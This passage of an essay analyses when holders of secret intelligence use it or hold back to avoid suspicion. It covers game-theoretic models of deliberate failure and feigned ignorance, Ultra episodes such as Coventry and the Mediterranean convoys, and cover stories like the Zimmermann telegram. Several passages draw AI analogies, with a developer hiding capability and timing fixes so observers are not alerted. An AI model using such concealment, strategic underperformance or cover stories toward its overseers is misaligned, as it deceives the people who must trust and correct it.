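Wang admits that the observer in this model only counts successes and failures, without asking whether the actor is failing on purpose. A regular pattern of three failures and a success would probably attract attention. Someone honestly guessing with a 25 percent success rate would repeat that pattern five times in a row only about once in 77,000 attempts. The actor could vary the number of failures between successes, but an observer who suspected deliberate failure wouldn't find the failures reassuring anyway. The Beta prior also can't assign a positive probability to the actor knowing everything, which is the possibility Germany needed to consider. Wang's partial defence is that an observer who loses only a quarter of the time may not much care whether the actor is informed.

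*Intelligence Breakthroughs*, a draft paper by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), models a spy and a target who both plan ahead. In each round, the target learns which of two actions suits its situation, and the spy may or may not be able to see what the target does. The target can take the unsuitable action to mislead the spy, but that action serves it less well. A spy who can't see the target's action makes a cautious middle choice. A spy who can see it may imitate this caution or act boldly on the information, which reveals that the spy can see.

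A suspicious target misleads often, so its behaviour isn't very informative at first. The listening spy therefore sometimes holds back. Each quiet round makes the target less suspicious and more open, so the spy gets better information and is more tempted to use it. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a spy is listening, and that a listening spy would act 60 percent of the time. After one quiet round, the target's estimate that a spy is listening falls to 29 percent.

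That fall depends entirely on the 60 percent. If the target believed that a listening spy would always hold back, it would learn nothing from a quiet round. An overseer with a reputation for extreme caution may therefore gain little trust by staying quiet.

Wang's actor takes some successes immediately, while this spy often waits, mostly because the two models differ in how suspicious the other side is at the start. Bils and colleagues also find that the spy should act at once when suspicion is low enough. In their model, however, a single bold act proves to the target that the spy is listening. They name Enigma as a case where this assumption fails, since the British could sink a ship without having read anyone's messages.

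*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) allows for such innocent explanations. In its example, a predator creeps up on its prey in a forest that sometimes makes noise on its own. If the predator steps only when the forest would have made a noise anyway, the prey hears exactly what it would hear in a safe forest. An AI developer would do the equivalent by repairing serious flaws only when human researchers were already reporting many similar ones.

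This perfect imitation works only if the prey isn't too suspicious at the start. Otherwise the sounds give it no reason to relax, and the predator has to make extra noise so that a later silence will seem reassuring. Suppose a safe forest is noisy half the time, and the prey initially puts the chance of danger at 60 percent and relaxes when its estimate falls to 50 percent. If the predator calms it as quickly as possible, the chance of noise is 67 percent in the first round, 75 percent after one noisy round and 83 percent after two. In each case, one silence lowers the prey's estimate to 50 percent. The longer a streak lasts, the more likely it is to continue, which an observer might notice from the order of events but not from a tally alone.

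The predator in this model needs only one successful attack at the end, whereas an overseer wants many separate gains. The lesson about initial suspicion should still apply, because imitating normal behaviour can't calm someone who already found that behaviour worrying.

The watched side may even benefit from knowing it is being watched. Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, studied games in which one player can buy imperfect information about the other's plans before play begins. One of their examples is an established shop chain that threatens a price war if a competitor opens nearby. A price war would hurt the chain too, so the competitor might ignore the threat. But if the competitor can look at the chain's plans and finds that it has decided to fight, it will stay away. In this example, spying occurs only when letting the watched player publicly commit to a plan first would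 change the outcome. The 1998 version of the paper adds that when spying is cheap, some established firms fight and others give way.

If the other side knows about a source, it can therefore use that source to make its threats believable. Solan and Yariv also found that in the simplest games, with two players and two choices each, the spying player acts on the purchased information as if it were certain, although it may be wrong.

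### Whether people can hold back

All this requires people to give up gains within their reach. In *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains*, Lee (2023) tested whether they would, with a two-stage hide-and-seek game. A seeker had a known chance of being able to see the hider's choice before guessing. A correct guess helped the seeker and hurt the hider, who could quit after the first stage. As Wang summarises the theory, a seeker who can see the choice should guess correctly at once if the first prize is large. If it is small, the seeker should act like someone who can't see the choice and wait for the second stage.

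A substantial share of the seekers who could see failed to feign ignorance, even though doing so would have been the better choice given how the hiders actually behaved. These seekers had mostly predicted the hiders' suspicions correctly, so misreading the hiders doesn't explain the mistake. People differed greatly in their willingness to hold back, and practice helped only moderately. The hiders judged the danger accurately and mostly responded well.

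The acting itself seems to be easier. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and then tried to play as if they hadn't. They needed about as many guesses as genuine players and reproduced the effect of uncertainty on decision times. Other people couldn't tell that they were pretending. But the experimenters had told these players to pretend, whereas Lee's seekers had to choose to give up a prize. Like the seekers, a commander who could win today's battle with a decrypt must choose whether to give up an immediate gain.

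### Full, partial or no use

In the 1960s the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied when a player benefits from using private information. In their model, two players repeat a game many times, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. The game has two possible versions, called states. The informed player knows which state they are in, while the observer knows only how likely each one is. The observer sees the informed player's moves but not the payoffs. If the informed player moves differently in the two states, the observer can work out the state from the moves.

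*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives three of Aumann and Maschler's examples. The informed player picks the top or bottom row, the observer picks left or right, and the numbers are the informed player's gains. In the first two examples, suppose the observer initially considers the states equally likely.

In the first, the best policy is not to use the information.

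| | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In state 1, the informed player can gain only by playing the top row. If the player does so every round, the observer will soon notice and always play right, and the gains will stop. The same happens with the bottom row in state 2. An informed player who ignores the state and picks a row at random gains 1/4 per round on average.

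In the second example, the best policy is to use the information fully.

| | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |

The bottom row is completely safe in state 1, and the top row is completely safe in state 2. Playing the safe row reveals the state, but the observer can't use that knowledge. Someone who picked rows at random would lose 1/4 per round.

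The third example rewards partial use. Suppose here that the observer starts with a belief of 2/3 in state 1.

| | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | -2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 | 0 | -1 |

When both players know the state, the informed player can gain 2/3 per round in state 1 but loses 2/3 in state 2. The observer initially believes state 1 has a probability of 2/3, so always revealing the state gives the informed player an average of 2/9, while ignoring the information gives 0. Suppose the informed player instead reveals state 1 three-quarters of the time when it occurs, and otherwise behaves as in state 2. If the observer sees no revelation, their belief in state 1 falls to 1/3, and at that belief the informed player can break even. A revelation occurs half the time overall and gains 2/3 per round, so the average rises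 from 2/9 to 1/3.

A similar calculation could apply to a government that wants rivals to know when its capability is strong but not when it is weak. If it always advertised its strength, rivals could infer weakness from its silence. Sometimes keeping quiet when it is strong makes that inference less reliable.

Aumann and Maschler's general rule uses a graph of what the informed player would earn by ignoring the information, for each belief the observer might hold. The best long-run average is the height of the lowest curve that lies on or above this graph and never bends upwards, like a string stretched over it. In the first example the graph is a hill, so the informed player gains nothing by changing the observer's belief. In the second it is a valley, and revealing the state moves the belief to one of the higher ends. In the third it dips between beliefs of 1/3 and 1, and partly revealing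 the state avoids the dip by moving the belief to one of those two points.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) proves that, for any payoff that depends only on the long run, the informed player needs to reveal information only once, at the beginning, and can then stop using it. The long-run condition seriously limits how well the result applies to wartime decisions, because no finite number of early rounds affects the payoff. Sinking a tanker in March 1943 would have no value in such a game, however much it helped the army in Tunisia.

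The advice also changes if the state can change. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the informed player may then alternate between periods of revealing and hiding information, because the observer's old knowledge goes out of date. This pattern fits AI better than a single revelation does, since a developer's hidden capability can change with each new model.

Having several observers creates another difficulty. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (Pahl 2021) gives the example of the United States negotiating with Russia and Iran. The United States might want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran, while each country watches how it treats the other. Suppose an informed player plays the first example above against one observer and the second against another, with the same state in both. If the observers couldn't watch each other's games, the player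 could hide the state from one and reveal it to the other, for a total of 1/4 per round. Hiding it from both or revealing it to both gives 0. Pahl found that under some conditions the informed player can still do as well as in two separate games, but under others it must do worse.

### What the observer believes

To use any of these models of suspicion, the actor needs to know what the observer believed at the start. In the worked example, the observer began with 1 success and 10 failures and stopped after a third success in a row. An observer who began with 10 successes and 100 failures would also start with an estimate of 9 percent, but would tolerate 23 successes in a row, because each new success changes a longer record less.

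The number of successes an observer tolerates also depends on the observer's limit. With the original tally, an observer whose limit is 1/5 tolerates only one success at the start, while one whose limit is 1/3 tolerates four. The actor can't find the limit by experiment without risking crossing it. Castellon Koltun and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir that when a player knows the state but not the observer's belief about it, the value of the game may never settle on a single figure, however long the game lasts.

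The British could sometimes read about German suspicions, including some of the inquiries into Enigma, in the Germans' own messages. An AI's overseer will rarely have such direct evidence of what a rival suspects, and may face several rivals with different prior beliefs and different thresholds for suspicion. If the overseer plans for the most suspicious rival, it will withhold many outputs that the others would never have noticed.

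## What codebreakers held back, and what it cost

In the models of suspicion, the owner of a secret sometimes deliberately gives up a gain to protect it. Popular histories of the Second World War describe governments doing this with terrible consequences, but the documents support some of these stories much better than others.

### Coventry, 14 November 1940

On the night of 14 November 1940, more than 400 German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. Many people still believe that Churchill had learned of the raid from Ultra and chose not to protect the city, because doing so would have shown the Germans that the British were reading Enigma.

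The story began with F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer whose book *The Ultra Secret* brought Ultra to public notice in 1974. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) compares his version with those in two other books of the 1970s. Winterbotham, writing from memory, said that a decrypt naming Coventry arrived at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street himself. Anthony Cave Brown wrote that Churchill had two full days' warning. William Stevenson wrote that the spymaster William Stephenson advised Churchill that Ultra was too valuable to risk by evacuating the city. All three accounts conflict with one another and with the air intelligence files.

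An Air Ministry note, reproduced in the National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940*, lists what officials had learned. On 11 November they heard that a captured airman had told his cellmate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, due at the full moon between the 15th and the 20th. Air Intelligence had planted the cellmate as an informer, according to Ghost Bombers' *Misdirection*, part of an online history of the raids. A decrypt that day showed that the Germans were planning a gigantic raid code-named Moonlight Sonata. By the 12th, Air Intelligence expected an attack in three phases, guided by radio beams, from air fleets with about 1,800 aircraft. It knew there were three alternative target areas, but not where they were.

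McIver writes that the Air Ministry believed the targets were in southern England, and that London was the most likely. One reason was a captured German map with four numbered target areas, all apparently in the south. Ghost Bombers' *Conclusions* explains the mistake. During the raid, a German aircraft over Coventry reported bombs in areas 1 and 3, so the numbers referred to parts of a single city.

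One better clue arrived early on 12 November, when R. V. Jones, a scientist in Air Intelligence, received a decrypt with settings for the German radio beams. When he plotted them, they pointed to Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. Nothing in the message connected these cities with Moonlight Sonata, and Jones later wrote that he had not seen the report of the prisoner's conversation, which might have suggested the connection. The decrypts also contained the code word *Korn*. Bletchley had already worked out that *Loge* meant London, and a German might well have chosen *Korn* for Coventry because it sounded like the start of the name. But Jones took the word to describe how a radar screen looks during jamming, and on the night after the raid Bletchley was still putting a question mark beside Coventry.

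So the British had several clues but failed to connect them, partly because British offices kept secrets from one another. Two days after the raid, Bletchley complained that it was not getting the air force's measurements of the beams, which would have helped it break the beam stations' key. The officer responsible apparently feared that outside information would "contaminate" the decrypts.

Churchill did read about Moonlight Sonata on the afternoon of the raid. McIver quotes the memoirs of John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries. Churchill was leaving for the country when he opened the latest box of decrypts in his car and told the driver to turn round. He believed London was the target, so he sent the women on his staff home before dark, sent two secretaries to a deep shelter, and waited on the Air Ministry roof for bombers that never came. R. V. Jones, who received the same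 decrypts as Winterbotham, said there was no three o'clock message. He travelled home that evening wondering where the raid would be.

The Air Staff had in any case ordered countermeasures at three that morning, which a government trying to look surprised would not have done. The plan, called Cold Water, called for British bombers to patrol over the German airfields, attack the bases of the specialist unit that flew along the beams, and follow the beams back to bomb the transmitters near Cherbourg. It also included jamming, a heavy raid on a German city, and as many night fighters and anti-aircraft guns as possible.

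The measures failed because the air force had few effective ways to stop bombers at night in 1940. Ghost Bombers adds that the sky was clear and the moon nearly full, so the German crews would probably have found Coventry without any beams.

The clearest warning about Coventry came from a prisoner's loose talk rather than codebreaking, which also counts against the idea that the city was sacrificed to protect Ultra. Had the British believed the warning, they could have reinforced the city with little danger to Ultra, because the Germans could have blamed a captured airman.

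*Eavesdropping on Hell* (Hanyok, 2005), a history written for America's National Security Agency, is right to call the Coventry story false. Its claim that Ultra carried no information on Coventry goes slightly too far, given the beam settings. *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* (Campbell, 1988), a review, cites a long appendix in Hinsley's official history as the answer to Cave Brown. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and was not a neutral judge, but anyone can now check the Air Ministry's own papers on this point.

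People still repeat the story that Churchill gave up Coventry to protect Ultra, although the evidence shows that nobody made that choice. The International Churchill Society (2013) complained about a play on the subject at a theatre in Coventry, and The Week's *History detective* reports hearing the story from people at the top of American intelligence. The belief matters more among officials, because those who hold it may think that great leaders have already settled how much a secret is worth.

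### The *Bismarck*'s supply ships, June 1941

In May 1941 the German navy sent tankers, supply ships and scouts into the Atlantic to support the battleship *Bismarck*. After sinking the *Bismarck*, the Royal Navy hunted these ships with the help of decrypts. The Admiralty, which directed the navy, reportedly decided to leave two of them alone, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, so that the Germans would not wonder how the British had found every one. British warships whose crews did not know of the plan then came across both by chance.

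The evidence for this plan is thin. Patrick Beesly, former deputy head of the Admiralty's submarine tracking room, described the hunt in a talk in Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977), *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*. He credited decrypts with the "mopping up" of seven tankers and supply ships and did not mention sparing any. Back to Normandy, an online chronology, attributes the discovery of the *Gonzenheim* on 4 June to decrypts, which contradicts the story of a chance meeting. The chronology is a weak source and Beesly was giving a short talk, so neither rules the plan out, but treating the plan as an established case of withholding would be unwise.

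Sparing a target can be difficult in practice. A plan to spare an enemy supply ship could only have worked if every British captain in the area had known to leave the ship alone, and an order to do so would have been very hard to explain without mentioning the source.

The British did not hide the sinkings themselves. On 7 June, *Vessels Sunk* (1941) in New Zealand's Waikato Times carried an Admiralty announcement that naval forces had "encountered" three supply ships and an armed trawler after the battle with the *Bismarck*. A few days later, Papers Past's *Intercepted & Sunk* reported two more and described an extended hunt across the oceans. So soon after a major battle, a large search was a believable explanation for the sinkings.

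Germany kept using Enigma but tightened its procedures. The naval historian Rohwer says that fears about the ciphers led the navy to introduce a new codebook for short signals and to disguise the map references in its messages. Beesly dates the first disguised references to November 1941. Each new disguise could take the British minutes to days to solve, and until then they could read that a submarine was heading somewhere but not where. Neither writer attributes these changes to the loss of the supply ships in particular, and by then the Germans had many losses to explain.

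In the same month, the Admiralty took a similar risk. It had captured Enigma settings from a German weather ship in May, but in mid-June the Germans replaced some of the tables that went with them. Without another capture, Bletchley would have lost the naval messages. According to *German weather ship Lauenburg*, an encyclopedia article, Hinsley and the Admiralty worried that seizing a second weather ship would show the Germans where they were vulnerable. They went ahead, and four warships set out on 25 June. According to a paper on the Crypto Cellar website, the keys from the two ships let Bletchley read the naval messages without delay in June and July, so the Admiralty could steer convoys around the submarines.

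The British were about to lose the source anyway, so they had little to gain by protecting it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, its persistence had fallen close to zero.

### The German police decrypts

The decrypts that reported mass shootings in the Soviet Union are much better documented. When Germany invaded in June 1941, police battalions and units of the SS, the Nazi party's armed force, followed the army and murdered Jews, communist officials and others. Telephone and telegraph lines were poor or wrecked, so these units reported to Berlin by radio. The police used a hand cipher that Bletchley could read.

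Hanyok thinks the first decrypt of this kind was a message of 18 July, in which a police regiment reported executing 1,153 Jewish "plunderers" near Slonim, in what is now Belarus. On 7 August an SS cavalry brigade reported a total of 7,819 executions, and the total for the central part of the front was about 30,000.

The British could do little to stop the killings because they had no forces nearby and the messages usually described massacres that had already happened. The Nazi leadership sent its plans by courier or gave orders in meetings, so radio operators could not intercept them. Hanyok's main exception is from October 1943, when police messages indicated that the Germans would soon round up the Jews of Italy. A warning might have saved people if Bletchley had read those messages in time and someone had passed the information on.

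In 1941, Churchill could tell the world about the killings. In a broadcast on 24 August, he said that the Germans were exterminating the people of whole districts, and described German police executing Russian "patriots". He did not say that the police were singling out Jews. Hanyok suggests that Churchill may not yet have understood this, and cites the historian Richard Breitman, whose work on the decrypts he uses throughout. Hanyok also says that Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt both feared the Germans would exploit any statement specifically about Jews as propaganda.

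The omission was probably not meant to protect the source, because Churchill mentioned the police in the same speech, and decrypts of police messages were Britain's only source on the massacres. To hide where his information came from, he should have left the police out. Hanyok finds no sign that Churchill thought about the danger of exposing the source, and is unsure whether his intelligence chiefs did.

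On 12 September Kurt Daluege, who commanded the German police units, ordered them to stop reporting executions by radio. In November the police also changed their cipher. British codebreakers believed that the broadcast had helped to cause both changes, and Hanyok considers this probable. He supposes that the order came nearly three weeks after the broadcast because officials in Berlin needed time to discuss what to do. But Daluege may already have been unhappy with the cipher. He may also have feared leaks from inside, since radio operators, code clerks and dispatchers all saw the reports. The argument for a link rests mainly on the timing and on what the codebreakers believed, so the broadcast may have sped up a decision that was already coming.

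The damage was smaller than it could have been. The new cipher happened to be easier to break than the old one. Some units also kept reporting killings by radio. In June 1942 Bletchley decrypted a message from Mogilev which said that the police had levelled a town and "liquidated" its inhabitants after a fight with partisans. Such reports had mostly stopped by the end of that year.

Hanyok stresses that the Germans could just as easily have picked a stronger cipher, and concludes that the Allies' best security policy was to never risk disclosure. That is hard to fault as security advice, but it accounts only for the danger to the source, not for the value of telling people about the massacres.

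Sometimes intelligence went unused because the codebreakers had not understood it, rather than because anyone held it back. On 11 January 1943 an SS officer in Lublin radioed to Berlin and Cracow the number of people killed in four death camps, with a total for 1942 of 1,274,166. Bletchley decrypted the message, but the text identified the camps only by single letters and referred to an operation whose name probably meant nothing to the analysts. Scholars did not recognise what the message was until 2001.

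### Silence after the war

The clearest decision to keep the police decrypts secret came after the fighting ended. Officials began collecting them in October 1942 for a dossier on war crimes. In May 1945 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, asked whether prosecutors at the Nuremberg trials could have the material. Edward Travis, the director of Bletchley, replied that prosecutors could have the police decrypts about the massacres, because these came from a simple hand cipher, but not the messages from concentration camps, because some of those came from Enigma.

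The prosecutors used neither. Telford Taylor, who led the American prosecution staff, had handled Ultra during the war and knew what such sources could provide. He later explained that captured documents, witnesses and the accused men's own statements had given the prosecution enough evidence. Hanyok finds another explanation more compelling, that British and American intelligence officials wanted to hide their codebreaking from any German resistance movement and any future enemy.

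That explains the silence about the camp messages. It is a weaker explanation for the police decrypts, because Travis had agreed to release them. Either someone more senior was more cautious than Travis, or Taylor was right that the prosecutors didn't think they needed the decrypts.

The decrypts might have been useful against less prominent men. Hanyok, again following Breitman, writes that leaving them out may have resulted in investigators not pursuing many junior officers and ordinary policemen immediately after the war. In 1982 the US Justice Department office looking for war criminals in America had to request copies from Britain through the National Security Agency. The public got access only in 1996 in the United States and 1997 in Britain, more than fifty years after the killings.

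Officials in 1945 had good reason to worry about the next enemy, but by 1990 secrecy had lost most of its purpose. Winterbotham had made Ultra public in 1974, and Hinsley's official history had discussed the police messages in the 1980s, although other historians still could not read them.

### How often secrecy was the reason

When the Allies failed to act on a German message, it was probably most often because they had read it too late or not at all. Rohwer worked out how often German submarines intercepted convoys on the North Atlantic route at different times.

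| Period | How quickly Bletchley read the submarines' messages | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | With little delay | 4% |
| Rest of 1941 | With short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | Hardly at all until December | 34% |

Rohwer says only a few more submarines were on the route in the second half of 1942 than a year earlier, so their number alone doesn't explain the rise. Tactics and escorts also changed, and the table cannot separate their effects. Even so, no documented act of restraint harmed the Allies nearly this much.

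Other decrypts went unused because nobody could deliver them safely. Hinsley says that Bletchley read a great deal of German traffic during the campaigns in Norway and France in 1940, but the British had not yet developed secure procedures for getting it to commanders. The need for secrecy thus kept the army from using this intelligence, though nobody had weighed the outcome of a particular battle against the risk to the source.

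Commanders also disbelieved good intelligence. In July 1942 an Admiralty analyst correctly judged that the German battleship *Tirpitz* had not left port to attack PQ 17, a convoy bound for Russia. Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, refused to accept this and ordered the convoy to scatter, which led to disaster. Sometimes good intelligence was not enough. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German attack plan in good time and still lost the island.

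The Allies did hold back to protect their source, but there is little evidence of it. Hanyok mentions that in April 1942 Churchill's intelligence briefings included a warning that a hasty attack on the headquarters of Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, might give Ultra away. But in June 1944, with the Normandy landings at stake, the Allies used decrypts to find the headquarters of the German armoured force there and bombed it the same day.

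The Americans seem to have held back less than the British. Kenneth Knowles, who handled this intelligence for the US Navy, recalled an attack on submarines meeting a tanker submarine to refuel in a remote part of the South Atlantic. The Americans' only other evidence was a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial fix from radio direction finding. Knowles remembered that the Americans sank the tanker and two of the others. The commander of a submarine that escaped questioned whether German communications were secure, but his superiors trusted their cipher. Knowles thought that the British had been cleverer with Ultra and the Americans "more daring", and admitted that the British had much more to lose.

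This suggests that the British passed up some attacks that the Americans would have made, but nobody can say how many. Under the rule that Churchill restated in March 1943, a commander who could not disguise the source of a decrypt was supposed to leave the target alone, except on great occasions. If bad weather grounded the reconnaissance aircraft and a convoy got through, the files might not show that anyone had considered attacking it. Hinsley notes that few recipients of Ultra recorded their views of it at the time. Campbell adds that Ministry of Defence staff had apparently destroyed some irreplaceable papers in the name of national security. He also reports a minority view among historians that excessive caution had made Ultra less useful than its admirers claimed.

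The files can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem that the Allies knew things in time when they didn't. Beesly warned that Bletchley's naval section often wrote its reports weeks or months after the events. Rohwer found an example in his study of two convoys of September 1943. A British summary suggested complete and up-to-date knowledge of the German plan, but the Germans had changed their orders after two days, and Bletchley needed five days to read the original ones. A historian who read only the summary might conclude that someone had known and kept quiet.

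Given these gaps, many small sacrifices could have gone unrecorded, such as a British captain letting a supply ship pass, but a large one is much less likely to have done so. Abandoning a city would have involved the Air Ministry, the air defences and Churchill's office, and two of the private secretaries who were with him that day later published accounts of what he had believed.

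## Cover stories

A plausible cover story describes a source that the enemy already believes in or could easily come to believe in. The enemy should see evidence for it before the attack, because an explanation that appears only after they become suspicious looks like an excuse. The story also has to fit earlier cover stories. A patrol's lucky sighting can explain one sunk ship, but if patrols find every convoy, the enemy will start to suspect that someone is telling them where to look.

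The cover stories that last longest are mostly true. Someone who already knows a fact can often find a second, ordinary way of learning it without much effort, and then let others see only that one.

### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a secret telegram instructing his envoy in Mexico to propose an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would give financial support, and Mexico would reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the codebreaking office of the British Admiralty, intercepted the telegram and read enough of it to see that it might bring the Americans into the war.

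*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of America's National Security Agency (NSA), explains why the British could not simply hand the telegram to the Americans. Publication could show the Germans that Room 40 was reading their codes. It could also show the Americans that Britain was reading their diplomatic cables, because the Germans had persuaded the American embassy in Berlin to forward the telegram, which the embassy could not read. The British decryption also still had gaps, which might make the Americans doubt it.

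Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, solved all three problems with a second copy. The German embassy in Washington had received the telegram in a fairly new code that the embassy in Mexico City did not have, so Washington forwarded the message in an older code, with a new date and heading. Hall got a copy of this version through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. Room 40 knew the older code well enough to fill the gaps, and anyone who compared the published text with the German files would conclude that the text had come from Mexico.

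The British also delayed because they hoped they would not need the telegram. Germany had just announced that its submarines would attack shipping without restriction, and the United States had broken off relations in response. According to the NSA article, Britain waited more than two weeks for the Americans to go further. The whole delay was about six weeks according to a lecture published by the NSA, but a little over five by the dates in the article. The telegram left Berlin on 16 January and reached Walter Page, the American ambassador in London, on 22 February.

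The British told Page that they had obtained the telegram in Mexico, and asked him not to reveal that it came from them. Officials in Washington then found the German embassy's coded message in the files of Western Union, the telegraph company, and sent it to London. There a member of the American embassy staff deciphered it with a key from Room 40. President Woodrow Wilson could now say truthfully that his own people had obtained and deciphered the telegram. The Americans now knew that Britain could read an old German code, which the British were prepared to "sacrifice," according to the U.S. Navy's *H-Gram 001*, but they still did not know that Britain was reading American cables.

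The public heard yet another story. According to the NSA article, the American government said it had obtained the telegram itself and could not explain how without endangering lives. According to the Navy's account, the public story was that a British agent had stolen a readable copy in Mexico.

American newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March. Hiding its origin made it harder to believe. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), a British government history, notes that some people dismissed it as Allied propaganda until Zimmermann admitted writing it. British planners could not have counted on his admission. The United States declared war on 6 April.

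Two days earlier, German investigators had finished a report on how the telegram got out. The NSA article prints a translation of that report. The investigators argued that if the Americans had read the newer code, they would have published the telegram with its Berlin date of 16 January. The published version was dated 19 January, when the German embassy in Washington sent it on. The investigators also doubted that anyone had broken the older code, because codebreakers usually recover only part of a message and the published text had no gaps, even though "Arizona" alone took four code groups. The American version also left out the serial number and the instruction to acknowledge receipt, which the investigators thought a codebreaker would have included to make the text look authentic.

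They concluded that somebody had probably betrayed the text, most likely at the Washington embassy, where twelve officials could open the filing cabinet. The American remark about endangered lives seemed to confirm it.

Hall had planned for the misleading date, but the complete text helped for a reason he may not have foreseen. The investigators had a fixed idea of what codebreaking could produce, and Room 40's text was too complete to fit it. They also repaired a flaw in the cover story themselves, as people may do once they have settled on an explanation. American reports claimed that Wilson already had the telegram when he broke off relations in early February. The investigators found it unlikely that he would have kept quiet for so long, but suggested that the traitor might have insisted on a delay.

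### Reconnaissance in the Mediterranean

A second copy could explain how the British got one telegram, but attacking the ships supplying Rommel's army in North Africa required a cover story they could use for months.

The British had already tried the basic method at the battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941, where their Mediterranean fleet defeated the Italian navy. Hinsley says that a few decrypted German and Italian messages made the victory possible. The fleet was based at Alexandria, hundreds of miles away, and could not have arrived in time without advance warning. Before it sailed, a British flying boat found the Italian cruisers, which gave the Italians an ordinary reason to expect trouble. Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the fleet's commander, wrote in his memoirs that he also went ashore with a suitcase, as if to play golf and stay the night, to mislead the Japanese consul. He returned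 to his flagship after dark.

From the summer of 1941 Bletchley regularly read an Italian machine cipher that gave details of the supply convoys. Hinsley described the procedure when answering a question after his 1993 talk, which *V-E Day* (2025) reprints. Planners in Cairo chose which ships to attack. They then sent an aeroplane or submarine to where it would sight the ships, without telling the crew why. The crew reported the sighting by radio, and the Germans and Italians intercepted the report. The attack could begin only after this. The planners also sent search missions to areas where they expected to find nothing, because their own crews would have noticed if every search had succeeded.

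This gave the Germans and Italians a real sighting, which they had learned about through their own listening service. It also let the British discuss the convoy safely among themselves. In November 1941 Churchill saw a naval signal from Malta with details of a convoy and worried that it endangered Ultra. In a reply quoted by Gilbert, Stewart Menzies, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, said the signal was based on an aircraft sighting which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts. Later that month Churchill asked General Claude Auchinleck to pass on such intelligence only as his own statements, with "no trace of origin and not too close a coincidence."

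The method allowed very heavy attacks. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley said that sinkings rose from 20 to 50 per cent of all ships sailed before and during Crusader, the British desert offensive of November 1941. In the second half of August 1942 the British destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41 per cent of the fuel, and in October 45 per cent of the cargo. A year after the lecture, Hinsley gave peaks of 40 to 60 per cent, including one just before the battle of Gazala in May 1942. The 1992 figures are more reliable because they are tied to particular dates, and because Hinsley also said in that lecture that the shipping decrypts had temporarily lost their value by early 1942.

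According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians explained their losses by assuming that the British had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when they had 25. They also imagined a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, which had three aeroplanes. They noticed that something extraordinary was happening, but the cover story led them to the wrong explanation.

That protected the cipher, but Germany still responded to the losses by sending more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean. These neutralised Malta, the base for many of the attacks, so the British could no longer do much to stop the convoys, though they could still read about them. The response also helped the British, because the 21 submarines Germany sent made up a third of its operational fleet in the Atlantic. An overseer who hides an advisor behind a cover story should expect rivals to react to the successes, whatever they believe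 caused them.

### Imaginary agents and miraculous radar

The British could not use reconnaissance to explain every action they took on decrypts. In the Atlantic, they mainly used decrypts to steer convoys away from submarines, so there was no attack before which they could send a spotter aircraft. The Germans might still notice that they were finding fewer convoys despite having more submarines at sea.

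Hinsley says that the British answered this with a rumour about radar. They told their pilots to describe, if captured, a device that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. They also let captured German submariners write home from prison camps. When the Germans investigated, their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and the inquiry blamed radar. The device did not exist, but radar did and was improving quickly, and the Germans could not easily check what the latest British set could do.

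The British also invented human sources. Churchill called decrypts "Boniface", and Deutsch explains in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* that the name was meant to make an enemy who came across it think of a super-agent. Messages to commanders in the Middle East carried a two-letter prefix of the kind used for reports from individual spies. When Britain sent summaries to the Soviet Union, it attributed them to senior German officers who were passing secrets through Switzerland. This story may not have fooled the Soviets for long, because their agent at Bletchley was supplying them with the decrypts themselves.

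A false source can make people trust good intelligence less. In May 1941 Churchill sent General Archibald Wavell the full text of a decrypt instead of the usual summary, because he thought the original wording was more impressive. Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's heavy bombers, received some information from Enigma without knowing its source. The historian Frederick Taylor thinks this helps explain why Harris resisted orders to concentrate on German oil plants. Harris didn't know that the people giving the orders could read German reports of the damage.

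According to one popular story, five ships left Naples for North Africa at a critical moment, and the British had no time to arrange a sighting. Churchill approved the attack anyway, and all five ships sank. To calm German suspicions, the British then supposedly radioed congratulations to a fictitious spy in Naples, in a code the Germans could read.

The evidence for the Naples spy story is poor. It seems to go back to Winterbotham, whose memory of Coventry was badly wrong. Hinsley doesn't mention it in either of his lectures, even though he was asked directly how the British disguised Ultra and used the Mediterranean as his main example. Unless a copy of the message or a German record of reading it turns up, the story is best treated as a legend. Something like it could have happened, but it would have been a weak cover, since the praise would have arrived only after the ships had sunk.

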